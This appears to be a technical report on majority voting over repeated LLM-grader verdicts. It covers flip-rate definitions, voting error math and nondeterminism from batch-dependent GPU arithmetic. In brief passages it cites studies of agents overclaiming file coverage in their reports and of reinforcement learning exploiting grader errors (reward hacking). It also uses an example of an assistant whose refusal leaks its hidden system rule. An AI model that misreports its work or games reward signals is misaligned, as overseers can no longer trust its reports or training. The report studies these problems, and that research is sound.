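# Majority voting over repeated verdicts from a single LLM grader

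## What repeated grading of one criterion measures

Many evaluations of large language models (LLMs) now use another LLM as a grader, which much of the literature calls an LLM judge. A person writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a good response should meet, and the grader is prompted to decide whether a response meets each one. A criterion verdict is the grader's binary answer, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", on one criterion for one fixed response. The grader sometimes gives different verdicts when it receives the same criterion and response twice. A common remedy is to call the grader several times and take the majority verdict. Judging this remedy requires knowing what the repeated calls measure.

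### One criterion, nine calls

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case condensed from a real one. A coding assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secrets from configuration files and never to mention that rule. A user asks it to open such a file and paste a payment key. The assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions in messages the user can see.

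Suppose the grader prompt contains the conversation and the criterion and ends with "Does the assistant meet this requirement? Answer yes or no." Nine calls with this exact prompt return yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes. Each "yes" counts as a vote for "satisfied", so the tally is six for and three against.

The pass probability, p, is the probability that one call returns "satisfied" for a given criterion, response, prompt and setting. Nobody observes p directly, but the vote fraction, the share of calls that return "satisfied", estimates it. For those nine answers, the estimate is 6/9, or 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.16. The majority vote is the verdict that more than half of the n calls return, which here is "satisfied". An odd n prevents ties. The modal verdict is the one the grader would give most often over unlimited calls, so it is "satisfied" if p is above one half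 and "not satisfied" if p is below.

The majority vote estimates the modal verdict and can be wrong. A grader with p = 0.4 has a modal verdict of "not satisfied", but it would still produce six or more yeses in nine calls about one time in ten.

Most criteria are less contentious than this invented one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify how 774 agent runs with incomplete file coverage had reported the gap. It allowed three possible verdicts instead of two and collected eight verdicts per run on byte-identical input. All eight agreed in 91.1% of the runs, and on average 97.7% of a run's verdicts matched its most frequent one. When a grader is this consistent, any benefit from repetition is limited to the few items on which its verdicts vary.

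### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each next token it computes a score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. With z<sub>i</sub> for the logit of token i and T for the temperature,

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

The serving software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens them before the draw.

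If the verdict is the first token and only "yes" and "no" have any appreciable probability, the odds of "yes" are exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 at temperature 1, so that p, the probability of "yes", is 0.67. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 4 to 1, and p rises to 0.80. At temperature 0.25 the odds are 16 to 1 and p is 0.94. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the odds to about 1.4 to 1, and p falls to 0.59. In this case, changing the temperature moves p towards or away from one half but never across it, so the modal verdict stays the same.

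As T approaches zero, the odds grow without limit and the draw stops being random. This limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Users select greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero, a case software has to handle separately because the formula would divide by zero. Even then, identical requests can return different text. Inference nondeterminism means differences in output between identical requests that come from the serving computation rather than from deliberate sampling. One cause is that other requests on the same machine can affect the arithmetic. A system has batch invariance if a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the machine processes with it.

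Real graders usually generate more than one token. Peng and colleagues' prompt for research reports requires an answer that begins with "yes" or "no", but their prompt for coding sessions asks for a short explanation before the result, and 17 of the 18 models they tested used some form of extended thinking. When reasoning comes before the verdict, each reasoning token is also sampled at random, so p becomes an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have produced. Greedy decoding follows only one of those lines, which may end in a different verdict from the most likely one at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to zero can therefore give a different answer from majority voting on the same criterion.

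If a grader answers immediately, p can be calculated without repeated calls. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ordinary generated verdicts with a score computed from the model's next-token probabilities for "Yes" and "No". At temperature 1, ignoring all other tokens, that score is p.

### Two quantities called "flip rate"

Papers on grader instability usually report a flip rate, but the term has at least two meanings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines it as the share of calls that depart from the most frequent verdict (the minority share). Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, defines it as the fraction of all pairs of runs on an item whose verdicts differ (run-pair disagreement). For single binary calls that return yes with probability p, the probability that two runs disagree is 2p(1−p), because they can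 return yes then no or no then yes, each with probability p(1−p).

For a criterion with p = 0.8, the same grader has a minority share of 20% and a run-pair disagreement of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

| Pass probability p | Minority share | Run-pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 9.5% |

In the nine hypothetical calls, the minority share is 3 in 9, or 33%. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of calls that disagree. The nine calls form 36 pairs, and 18 of them contain one yes and one no, so the flip rate is 50%.

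Converting a published average from one definition to the other requires item-level data. Two graders can both average a 10% minority share and still differ in run-pair disagreement. If every criterion has p = 0.9 for the first grader, its run-pair disagreement is 18%. If the second grader gives the same verdict on every run for four criteria in five, and the fifth has p = 0.5, its run-pair disagreement is 10%.

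The confusion shows up within papers as well as between them. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models choose between pairs of responses, 50 times per question, and found a mean flip rate of 13.6%, which the paper glosses as roughly one evaluation in seven changing on a re-run. But the chance that a re-run changes the verdict is run-pair disagreement, which is at least as large as the minority share. With only two outcomes, a mean minority share of 13.6% would allow a re-run to change anything from 13.6% to about 23.5% of verdicts. (Yagubyan's judges could also declare a tie, which is how one question reached a flip rate of 56%; a binary minority share cannot pass 50%. The order of the two responses varied between trials too, so not all of that flipping need come from sampling.)

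Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a different measure, the "position flip rate", which is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the evaluator swaps the order of two responses. Swapping the order changes the input, so this is not a repeat. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a "wiggle rate", the fraction of repeat trials that depart from a baseline verdict. If the baseline is itself a single call at the same setting, the expected wiggle rate is again 2p(1−p). Ayyagari also reports a waver fraction, the share of items on which the verdict changed at least once, and warns that it grows with the number of runs. For a criterion with p = 0.95, the verdicts split at least once in about 14% of sets of three calls and about 40% of sets of ten. A reader can therefore tell very little about which grader is steadier from a flip rate of 5% in one paper and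 14% in another without knowing how each rate is defined and, for some measures, how many runs it covers.

### Stability and correctness

All of these measures compare a grader with itself. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) define self-reliability as a judge's agreement with itself over several runs at the same settings. For one criterion, stability is agreement with the grader's own most common verdict, which a single call matches with probability equal to the larger of p and 1−p.

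A verdict is correct if it matches the gold label, the adjudicated human verdict used as the standard. To produce their gold labels, Peng and colleagues had two groups of people independently label 2,458 pairs of output and criterion. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and the researchers went back to the evidence to settle the rest.

In the coding assistant example, the gold label is "not satisfied" because the reply disclosed the hidden rule, although it was right to refuse. Six of the nine imagined calls were therefore wrong, as was their majority. More generally, a criterion with p = 0.8 has a stability of 80% whatever the gold label is, but a single call is correct 80% of the time if the label is "satisfied" and 20% of the time if it is "not satisfied". We can estimate p from repeated calls, but we can't determine from them which label is correct.

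A grader can be highly consistent and still be systematically wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature zero on choices between two responses. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, yet their choices favored one position by 19 and 12.5 percentage points from an even split, respectively. A judge that always picked the first response would have perfect reliability, as would a criterion grader that always answered "satisfied".

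In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found that checklist verdicts leaned toward acceptance. Zhu constructed short science answers, each with a known subset of ten elements, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check which elements were present. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. This asymmetry can be detected only by comparing the verdicts with the gold labels. According to Zhu, agreement across repeated samples from one prompt measures only decoding noise.

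Repetition measures stability only for the prompt in use, because p depends on the prompt's wording. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a judge, JEV, whose decisions did not change in 96 repeated requests. When the researchers paraphrased the rubric, four of 48 decisions changed. The numbers are small, but they show that a verdict that is unanimous over repeats may still change when the prompt is reworded.

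### What the verdicts are for

How much these errors matter depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, an evaluator averages many verdicts. One wrong verdict among a thousand equally weighted criteria moves the score by 0.1 percentage points, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, in Ayyagari's comparisons of whole responses, rather than single criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 4.9% of run pairs on the Arena-Hard benchmark, but the sets of top-ranked models were identical in all ten runs. Systematic errors do not cancel. Zhu's grader credited the average answer with 0.46 too many elements out of ten, and grading more answers would not reduce that error.

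In reinforcement learning, the verdicts become the reward used to train a model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the verifier returns a 0 or 1 for each criterion and a weighted combination of these gives the response a single reward between 0 and 1. An error on a heavily weighted criterion therefore changes the reward more than an error on a minor one. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), some criteria describe pitfalls, and a confirmed violation cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion, so one mistaken verdict can erase an otherwise good score.

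Training also favors outputs that benefit from grading errors, which a benchmark does not do. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning finds and exploits noise in the reward. In its example, a criterion against alliteration was marked as failed because the verifier flagged the phrase "his heart". This error seems to come more from ambiguous wording than from chance. A random flip mostly makes the reward noisier, but when the grader consistently misreads a criterion, the model can learn to exploit the error.

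Release checks use a threshold to turn a score into a decision. A wrong verdict can change that decision only when the response's score is close to the pass mark. Zhu's grader got 4.72% of individual verdicts wrong, but with a pass mark of six elements out of ten, it made the wrong pass-or-fail decision on 10% of responses. If a check requires every criterion to pass, one false "not satisfied" blocks the response, and one false "satisfied" can let through a response that should have failed.

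There are four views on how to handle a grader that gives inconsistent verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier, Yagubyan, and Peng and colleagues all see value in voting, which brings the reported verdict closer to the modal one. Others would remove the randomness with greedy decoding and a serving system whose arithmetic repeats exactly, so that one call is enough. A third group would keep the fraction of votes, because a majority verdict hides the difference between six votes out of nine and nine out of nine, which they consider useful. A fourth group would use the extra calls to consult several different judges, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does when it builds a training reward from an ensemble; to get a second opinion only on uncertain cases, as in *JEV-as-a-Judge*; or to rewrite the criterion until the grader agrees with the person who wrote it.

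## The case for taking a majority vote

Each call to a grader is a random draw from the same distribution of verdicts. If a criterion has p = 0.8, a single call returns the grader's less common verdict one time in five, and an evaluator can't tell from the output when this has happened. Over several calls, the share of "satisfied" verdicts usually lies closer to p than a single verdict can, so the majority is more likely than a single call to match the grader's more common verdict. Advocates regard the difference between a single verdict and the more common one as sampling noise, which an evaluator can remove by paying for more calls. Yagubyan concludes that verdicts from single trials are preliminary estimates and recommends at least 10 to 20 trials for evaluations that need high confidence.

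Voting also needs no labels, training or access to token probabilities, and it works with any grader that samples its output.

### From juries to graders

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. His jury theorem assumes an odd number of jurors who vote independently on a question with one correct answer, each with the same probability of voting correctly. If that probability is above one half, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be correct, with a probability that approaches 1 as the jury grows. If it is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be correct, so a single juror is best.

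To see why, suppose two jurors join. Their votes can change the result only if the existing jury is split by a single vote. They correct a wrong verdict if the correct side was one vote behind and both vote correctly, and they overturn a correct verdict if that side was one vote ahead and both vote incorrectly. If each juror votes correctly with probability c, the probabilities of these two cases are proportional to c²(1−c) and c(1−c)². The first is more likely whenever c is above one half.

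Condorcet's argument can be applied to a grader by replacing the correct verdict with the modal verdict, the one the grader returns most often. His condition is then that a single call returns the modal verdict with probability above one half, which is true by definition unless the two verdicts are equally likely. As the number of calls grows, the majority therefore converges on the modal verdict, which may still be wrong.

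Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, extended voting to repeated samples from one language model. The usual approach to an arithmetic problem at the time was to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and decode greedily. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many lines of reasoning and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. In one of their examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The greedy answer is 40, because it subtracts the first 20 miles but not the last 15. Two sampled answers reach the correct 25 by different reasoning. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school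 math problems.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, so the wrong votes are split and the right answer can win with well under half the total. A binary grader doesn't have this advantage because it has only one possible wrong verdict, so the right one needs more than half the votes. PaLM's gain of 6.3 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, fits this explanation, although PaLM also had less room to improve there because it started at 75.3%.

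Randomness was a nuisance in these experiments, but it was also useful. Wang and colleagues compared a vote over 40 sampled answers with a vote over 40 greedy answers, each produced with the prompt's worked examples in a different order. LaMDA 137B, another Google model, solved 27.7% of the GSM8K problems with the sampled vote, 19.2% with the reordered prompts, and 17.1% with one greedy answer. Most of the benefit seems to have come from varied reasoning, which greedy decoding suppresses.

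*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that majority voting converges on the most probable answer, where an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. For a grader that reasons before its verdict, the sum for "satisfied" is p, so voting pools all the lines of reasoning the model might have followed about a criterion.

Peng and colleagues describe majority voting as common practice for LLM judges and trace it to self-consistency. Sampling at temperature 1, they compared majority votes over three, five, seven and nine calls with a single call. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority of three runs agreed with human labels more often than a single run could be expected to. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade each short answer to a science question ten times, kept the grade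 only if a large enough majority agreed, and set the rest aside for a human.

### How often a majority misses the modal verdict

Let q be the probability that one call departs from the modal verdict, which is the smaller of p and 1−p. With n odd, the majority departs from the modal verdict if at least (n+1)/2 of the calls do. The probability that exactly k of them do is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n, times q<sup>k</sup>(1−q)<sup>n−k</sup>. Adding up the cases gives the error of an n-vote majority:

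$$e_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

With three votes, the sum is 3q²(1−q), the probability that exactly two votes differ from the modal verdict, plus q³, the probability that all three do. If p = 0.8, then q = 0.2 and the terms are 0.096 and 0.008, so the majority differs from the modal verdict 10.4% of the time.

| Pass probability p | 1 call | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
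|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The error is the same for p and 1−p, so the row for 0.8 also applies to a criterion with p = 0.2, which the grader usually marks "not satisfied".

Voting helps most where the grader already leans clearly one way. At p = 0.8, nine votes cut the error rate by about 90%. At p = 0.6, they cut it by only about a third.

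The results look worse when measured as disagreement between two runs, which is what someone sees when they repeat an entire evaluation. If a nine-vote majority misses the modal verdict with probability e, two such majorities disagree with probability 2e(1−e). When a single call returns the modal verdict with probability p = 0.8, two nine-vote majorities disagree 3.8% of the time, compared with 32% for two single calls. At p = 0.6, the majorities disagree 39.1% of the time, compared with 48% for single calls.

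A simpler formula shows how the error depends on n and p. Take p above one half and score each call 1 if it returns the modal verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The average score should be p, and the majority goes wrong only if the average falls below one half, a shortfall of at least p−½. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Substituting the shortfall gives

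$$e_n \le \exp\!\left(-2n\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

*Odds Law* (2026) states the same bound with the correct answer in place of the modal one and presents it as a quantitative form of Condorcet's theorem. The bound is a poor estimate of the error. For nine votes at p = 0.8, the bound is 19.8%, while the true error is 2.0%. It is more useful for showing how the number of calls must grow as p approaches one half. The bound depends on the square of the distance from one half, so a criterion three times closer to one half needs about nine times as many calls for the same reliability. The exact sums agree fairly well with this, since getting the error below 5% takes seven calls at p = 0.8 and 67 at p = 0.6.

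### What happens to an average over many criteria

A rubric-based evaluation contains many criteria with different pass probabilities. Suppose the pass probability p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The figures for this case were calculated for this report, not taken from a published result.

With one call, the error on a criterion is the smaller of p and 1−p. It climbs steadily from 0 to 0.5 and back down again, so its average is 25%. With three votes the error is 3q²−2q³, which is the two-term sum from before, multiplied out. Averaging it over the possible values of q, from 0 to one half, gives

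$$2\int_0^{1/2} \left(3q^2 - 2q^3\right)\,dq = \frac{3}{16} \approx 18.8\%$$

The same integral gives 5/32 for five votes and 63/512 for nine. For any odd number of votes n, the average error is half the probability that n+1 fair coin tosses split evenly between heads and tails. Ten tosses split evenly 24.6% of the time, so the average error for nine votes is 12.3%.

| Votes | Error at p = 0.8 | Average error, p spread evenly |
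|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.6% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 12.3% |
| 41 | under 0.01% | 6.1% |

For large n, the average error approaches 0.4/√n. The vote fraction has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) when p is near one half, so a majority runs a serious risk only on criteria within a few multiples of that distance. Write d for the distance between p and one half. By the bell-curve approximation, the error on a criterion is the chance that a standard normal variable Z exceeds 2d√n. Adding this up over both sides of one half gives

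$$2\int_0^{\infty} P\!\left(Z > 2d\sqrt{n}\right)\,dd = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\int_0^{\infty} P(Z > z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

(The upper limit should be one half, but the chance is negligible by then.)

Halving the average error therefore takes roughly four times as many calls, as in the step from nine votes to 41. Extra votes quickly remove errors on the clear criteria, so the errors that remain are increasingly on close ones. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, criteria with p between 0.4 and 0.6 make up a fifth of the total but account for 36% of the errors with one call and 62% with nine votes.

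Real criteria are usually clearer than this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* used a highly consistent judge that gave eight verdicts per run. The researchers repeatedly picked one of the eight at random for each run and recalculated their main results. None of the headline rates moved by as much as one percentage point, so voting would have changed very little in that study.

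Deng and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check on how many items are close calls. When answers were graded simply as correct or incorrect, a grade met the lowest threshold, 0.55, if at least six of ten runs matched. Assuming every run returned a usable grade, only an even split would fail, and 1.8% of answers did. If p were evenly spread, every count from zero to ten would be equally likely, and one answer in 11, or 9.1%, would split evenly. By this estimate, close calls were about a fifth as common as in an even spread. The average error for large n shrinks in the same proportion, to about 0.08/√n. Halving it still takes four times as many calls, as long as some criteria have p arbitrarily close to one half.

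An evaluator can't predict from an average flip rate how much voting will help. The two graders compared earlier both have an average minority share of 10%. For the one with p = 0.9 on every criterion, nine votes reduce run-pair disagreement from 18% to about 0.2%. The other varies only on criteria with p = 0.5, so its disagreement stays at 10% however many votes are taken. Yagubyan's two judges had median flip rates of only 4% and 6%, far below their means of about 14%, so most of the instability came from a minority of the questions. Their measured gain from repetition also tails off, as one would expect from a mixture of stable and unstable questions.

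### What the calculation assumes

The formulas require the calls to be independent once the criterion, response, prompt and setting are fixed. Calls meet this condition if each one draws its own random numbers and the service computes a fresh answer each time. They don't if a cache returns a stored answer, since nine copies of one draw carry no more information than the first. Sampling nine verdicts from a single explanation also violates the condition, because any error in the explanation can affect all nine. Partial dependence reduces precision too. If every pair of calls has a correlation of 0.1, the fraction from nine votes is only as precise as one from five independent votes.

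Repeated calls to the same model can be independent on a single criterion even if the model tends to repeat its mistakes, because p for that criterion already includes that tendency. Repeated mistakes do cause a problem when someone puts a grader's overall accuracy into Condorcet's formula. If a grader is right on 90% of calls overall, the formula predicts that nine-vote majorities will be wrong about once in 1,100 cases. That prediction would be correct only if the grader had a 90% chance of being right on each criterion.

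Every call must also have the same input and setting. Evaluators often break this rule to save money by asking for verdicts on many items in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this practice with five open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and 25 items per prompt. Randomly regrouping the items changed 11–22% of decisions on two tasks, spotting harmful social-media comments and grading short answers. The models decoded greedily, so sampling noise was not the cause.

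When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine reorderings of each group, 52–60% of the changes remained, partly because reordering doesn't change which items share the prompt. A majority over fifteen new random groups still disagreed with grading the items one at a time on 8.4–17.8% of decisions. These votes estimate an item's most common verdict when it is graded in a group, which can differ from its most common verdict when it is graded alone. Their mathematical model also produces a square root like the one above. When the context has only a small effect on the underlying scores, averaging the scores over M contexts divides the number of changed decisions by only about √M, and a majority vote divides it by less.

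It is risky to group criteria into one call to make up for the extra calls that voting requires. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding session into one call, every model they tested scored lower against the gold labels than with one criterion per call, often by more than ten points.

The formulas also assume an odd n, because an even number of calls can tie. If the evaluator settles ties with a coin flip, the last call has no benefit. Four votes miss the modal verdict exactly as often as three, and ten as often as nine. The extra vote matters only when it turns a one-vote majority into a tie, and it does this equally often to majorities for the modal verdict and majorities against it. A fixed rule for ties is worse in one respect, because it favors one verdict. If ties in four calls count as "not satisfied", then "satisfied" needs three votes out of four to win.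 At p = 0.5, the calls tie 37.5% of the time and "satisfied" wins only 31% of the time.

When their parsing and correction rules can't extract a verdict from an answer, Peng and colleagues give it a random label. If u is the share of unreadable answers and p is the probability of "satisfied" among the readable ones, random labels change the pass probability to (1−u)p + u/2. This moves it closer to one half but not past it, so the more likely verdict stays the same but takes more votes to find. With p = 0.8 and one answer in ten unreadable, the pass probability falls to 0.77, and the chance that a nine-vote majority misses the more likely verdict rises from 2.0% to 3.5%.

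Counting unreadable answers as "not satisfied" is riskier because it can reverse the modal verdict. At p = 0.54, again with one answer in ten unreadable, the chance of a "satisfied" vote falls below half, to 0.486. Calling the grader again until it gives a readable answer avoids this and keeps n odd. It can still bias the result if the unreadable answers would have favoured one verdict, for example because the model tends to reach its output limit when arguing against the response.

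The evaluator can instead keep "unreadable" as a third outcome, much as Yagubyan's judges could declare a tie. Nine calls might then return four "satisfied", three "not satisfied" and two "unreadable", so that no outcome has more than half the votes. Taking the most common outcome still finds the grader's most likely answer in the long run. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with K votes and m possible answers, the most likely answer fails to win with probability at most (m−1)exp(−Kγ²/2), where γ is its lead in probability over the runner-up. For two verdicts, γ is the distance between p and 1−p, and the formula reduces to the Hoeffding bound above.

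## The case for removing the randomness at its source

An evaluator who uses majority voting accepts that the grader's verdicts vary and makes extra calls to average out the variation. The alternative is to make identical requests return identical verdicts, so that one call per criterion is enough. Anyone with the same model and setup could then repeat the evaluation, get the same reasoning word for word, and check how the grader reached a disputed verdict. If verdicts vary between identical requests, an auditor who gets a different answer on a second run can't tell whether something in the system has changed or the difference is random.

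Many evaluators assume their grader is already deterministic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM-as-judge workflows among the systems that rely on greedy decoding to produce the same output whenever the prompt is the same. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits it compares can differ slightly between calls.

### How a rounding error becomes a different verdict

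Computers store most of the numbers in an LLM with a limited number of significant digits, so nearly every addition involves rounding, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run LLMs. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, so any sum between 1 and the midpoint, about 1.0039, rounds down to 1.

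$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 \;\to\; 0.0043 + 1.0 \;\to\; 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1.0 + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1.0$$

In the first order, the two small numbers together are large enough to push the total past the midpoint, but in the second, rounding removes each one when it is added to the 1.

An LLM computes each token from a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. Programs called kernels divide this work among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes several requests together in a batch. A large batch contains enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum across several cores and then add the partial results. These kernels therefore add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

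Batch size depends on how many requests other people are sending at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. (These requests remain separate, unlike the items that Xie and Alanwar grouped into one prompt.)

The resulting changes in the logits are usually too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities of the top two tokens at the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step in one logit may therefore have been enough to close the gap.

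If a greedy grader answers "yes" or "no" immediately, a small shift in its logits can change the verdict only when those two tokens are nearly tied. A shift of 0.125 in the difference between their logits could change the verdict only on criteria where the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 is between about 0.47 and 0.53.

When a grader reasons before giving its verdict, rounding can change any token it writes. Suppose rounding changes one token in a thousand. An explanation of 300 tokens then has a 26% chance of containing at least one change, and 3,000 tokens of reasoning have a 95% chance. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text. In the coding-assistant example, rounding might decide a near-tie between starting the explanation with the assistant's refusal and starting with its mention of the hidden rule, and the two openings could lead to opposite verdicts.

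In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this divergence with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, they almost never matched again for more than a few tokens at a time.

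### The Thinking Machines experiment

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, provides the clearest evidence that batch size is responsible for the randomness. A common explanation at the time was "concurrency + floating point", which holds that a GPU's cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and the hardware adds up their results as they arrive.

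The lab rejected this explanation because a GPU can run many cores at once and still give repeatable results. It multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got an identical result each time. Adding results in order of arrival requires an operation called an atomic add, which the computation of an LLM's next token typically doesn't use. Kernels can avoid atomic adds with little loss of speed, for example by splitting a sum into fixed parts and combining them in a fixed order. A server that received the same set of requests would therefore return identical outputs. Each user sees variation because the other requests in the set keep changing.

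Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage to illustrate the mistaken explanation, and the same wording appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. Their measurements don't depend on that explanation, because they varied the batch size and hardware directly. Atomic adds may still matter in some systems. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some libraries use them for speed, although Gond and colleagues agree with the lab that the kernels LLMs use to generate text don't use them.

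To see how much text varies in practice, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended just after Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

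The lab then replaced the kernels with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, and all 1,000 completions were identical. Eliminating the variation this way is much stronger evidence about its cause than a correlation between server load and output would be.

The experiment used one prompt and compared whole texts, so it doesn't show how often a grader's verdict would change. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and a grader could similarly word its reasoning in 80 ways and reach the same verdict each time.

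### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Processing every request alone is the simplest way to remove the effect of the batch, but it wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Batch-invariant kernels keep the batches and fix the order in which each request's numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only three operations, because the others in an LLM work on each number separately and involve no long sums.

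Normalization is the easiest of the three. It rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. If the kernel assigns each token's whole list to a single core, the order of addition stays the same however many tokens the batch contains. But some cores are idle when the batch is small, because the kernel can no longer split a list between them.

Matrix multiplication is harder because fast kernels vary with batch size in more ways. For small batches, they may split each sum across cores or switch to hardware instructions that work on smaller blocks and can add the numbers in a different order. The lab used one configuration for every batch size, and reports that this was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown when they tested the lab's kernel on a matrix operation from Llama 3.1 8B. The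 kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% slower than cuBLAS at 527 trillion. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the hardware and the shape of the matrices.

Attention, the operation that lets a token draw on the tokens before it, adds across tokens as well as within each one. Its result can therefore depend on how the server divides up the text. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in memory and 48 new ones. Processing the two groups separately takes five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 together takes four, which changes the order of addition. The lab avoided this by putting the new tokens into the same memory layout as the stored ones before starting the calculation.

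Long texts raise another problem, because attention usually has to split its sums across cores to run quickly. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server is busier. The lab instead fixed the part size at 256 tokens, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load.

The lab tested speed by generating 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with Qwen3 8B on a server with one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running LLMs, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard version.

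### Causes other than the batch

Batch invariance fixes the order of addition on one setup, but it doesn't make the arithmetic more precise or make different setups agree. Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero.

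This was the most extreme case. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning first, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points in BF16 on the same problems. Its answers also varied far less in length, with an average standard deviation of 211 tokens per question, compared with 9,190 for the reasoning model. This fits the mechanism, since a longer text gives rounding more chances to change a token. FP32 left some differences on the other benchmarks, but accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point in the main results.

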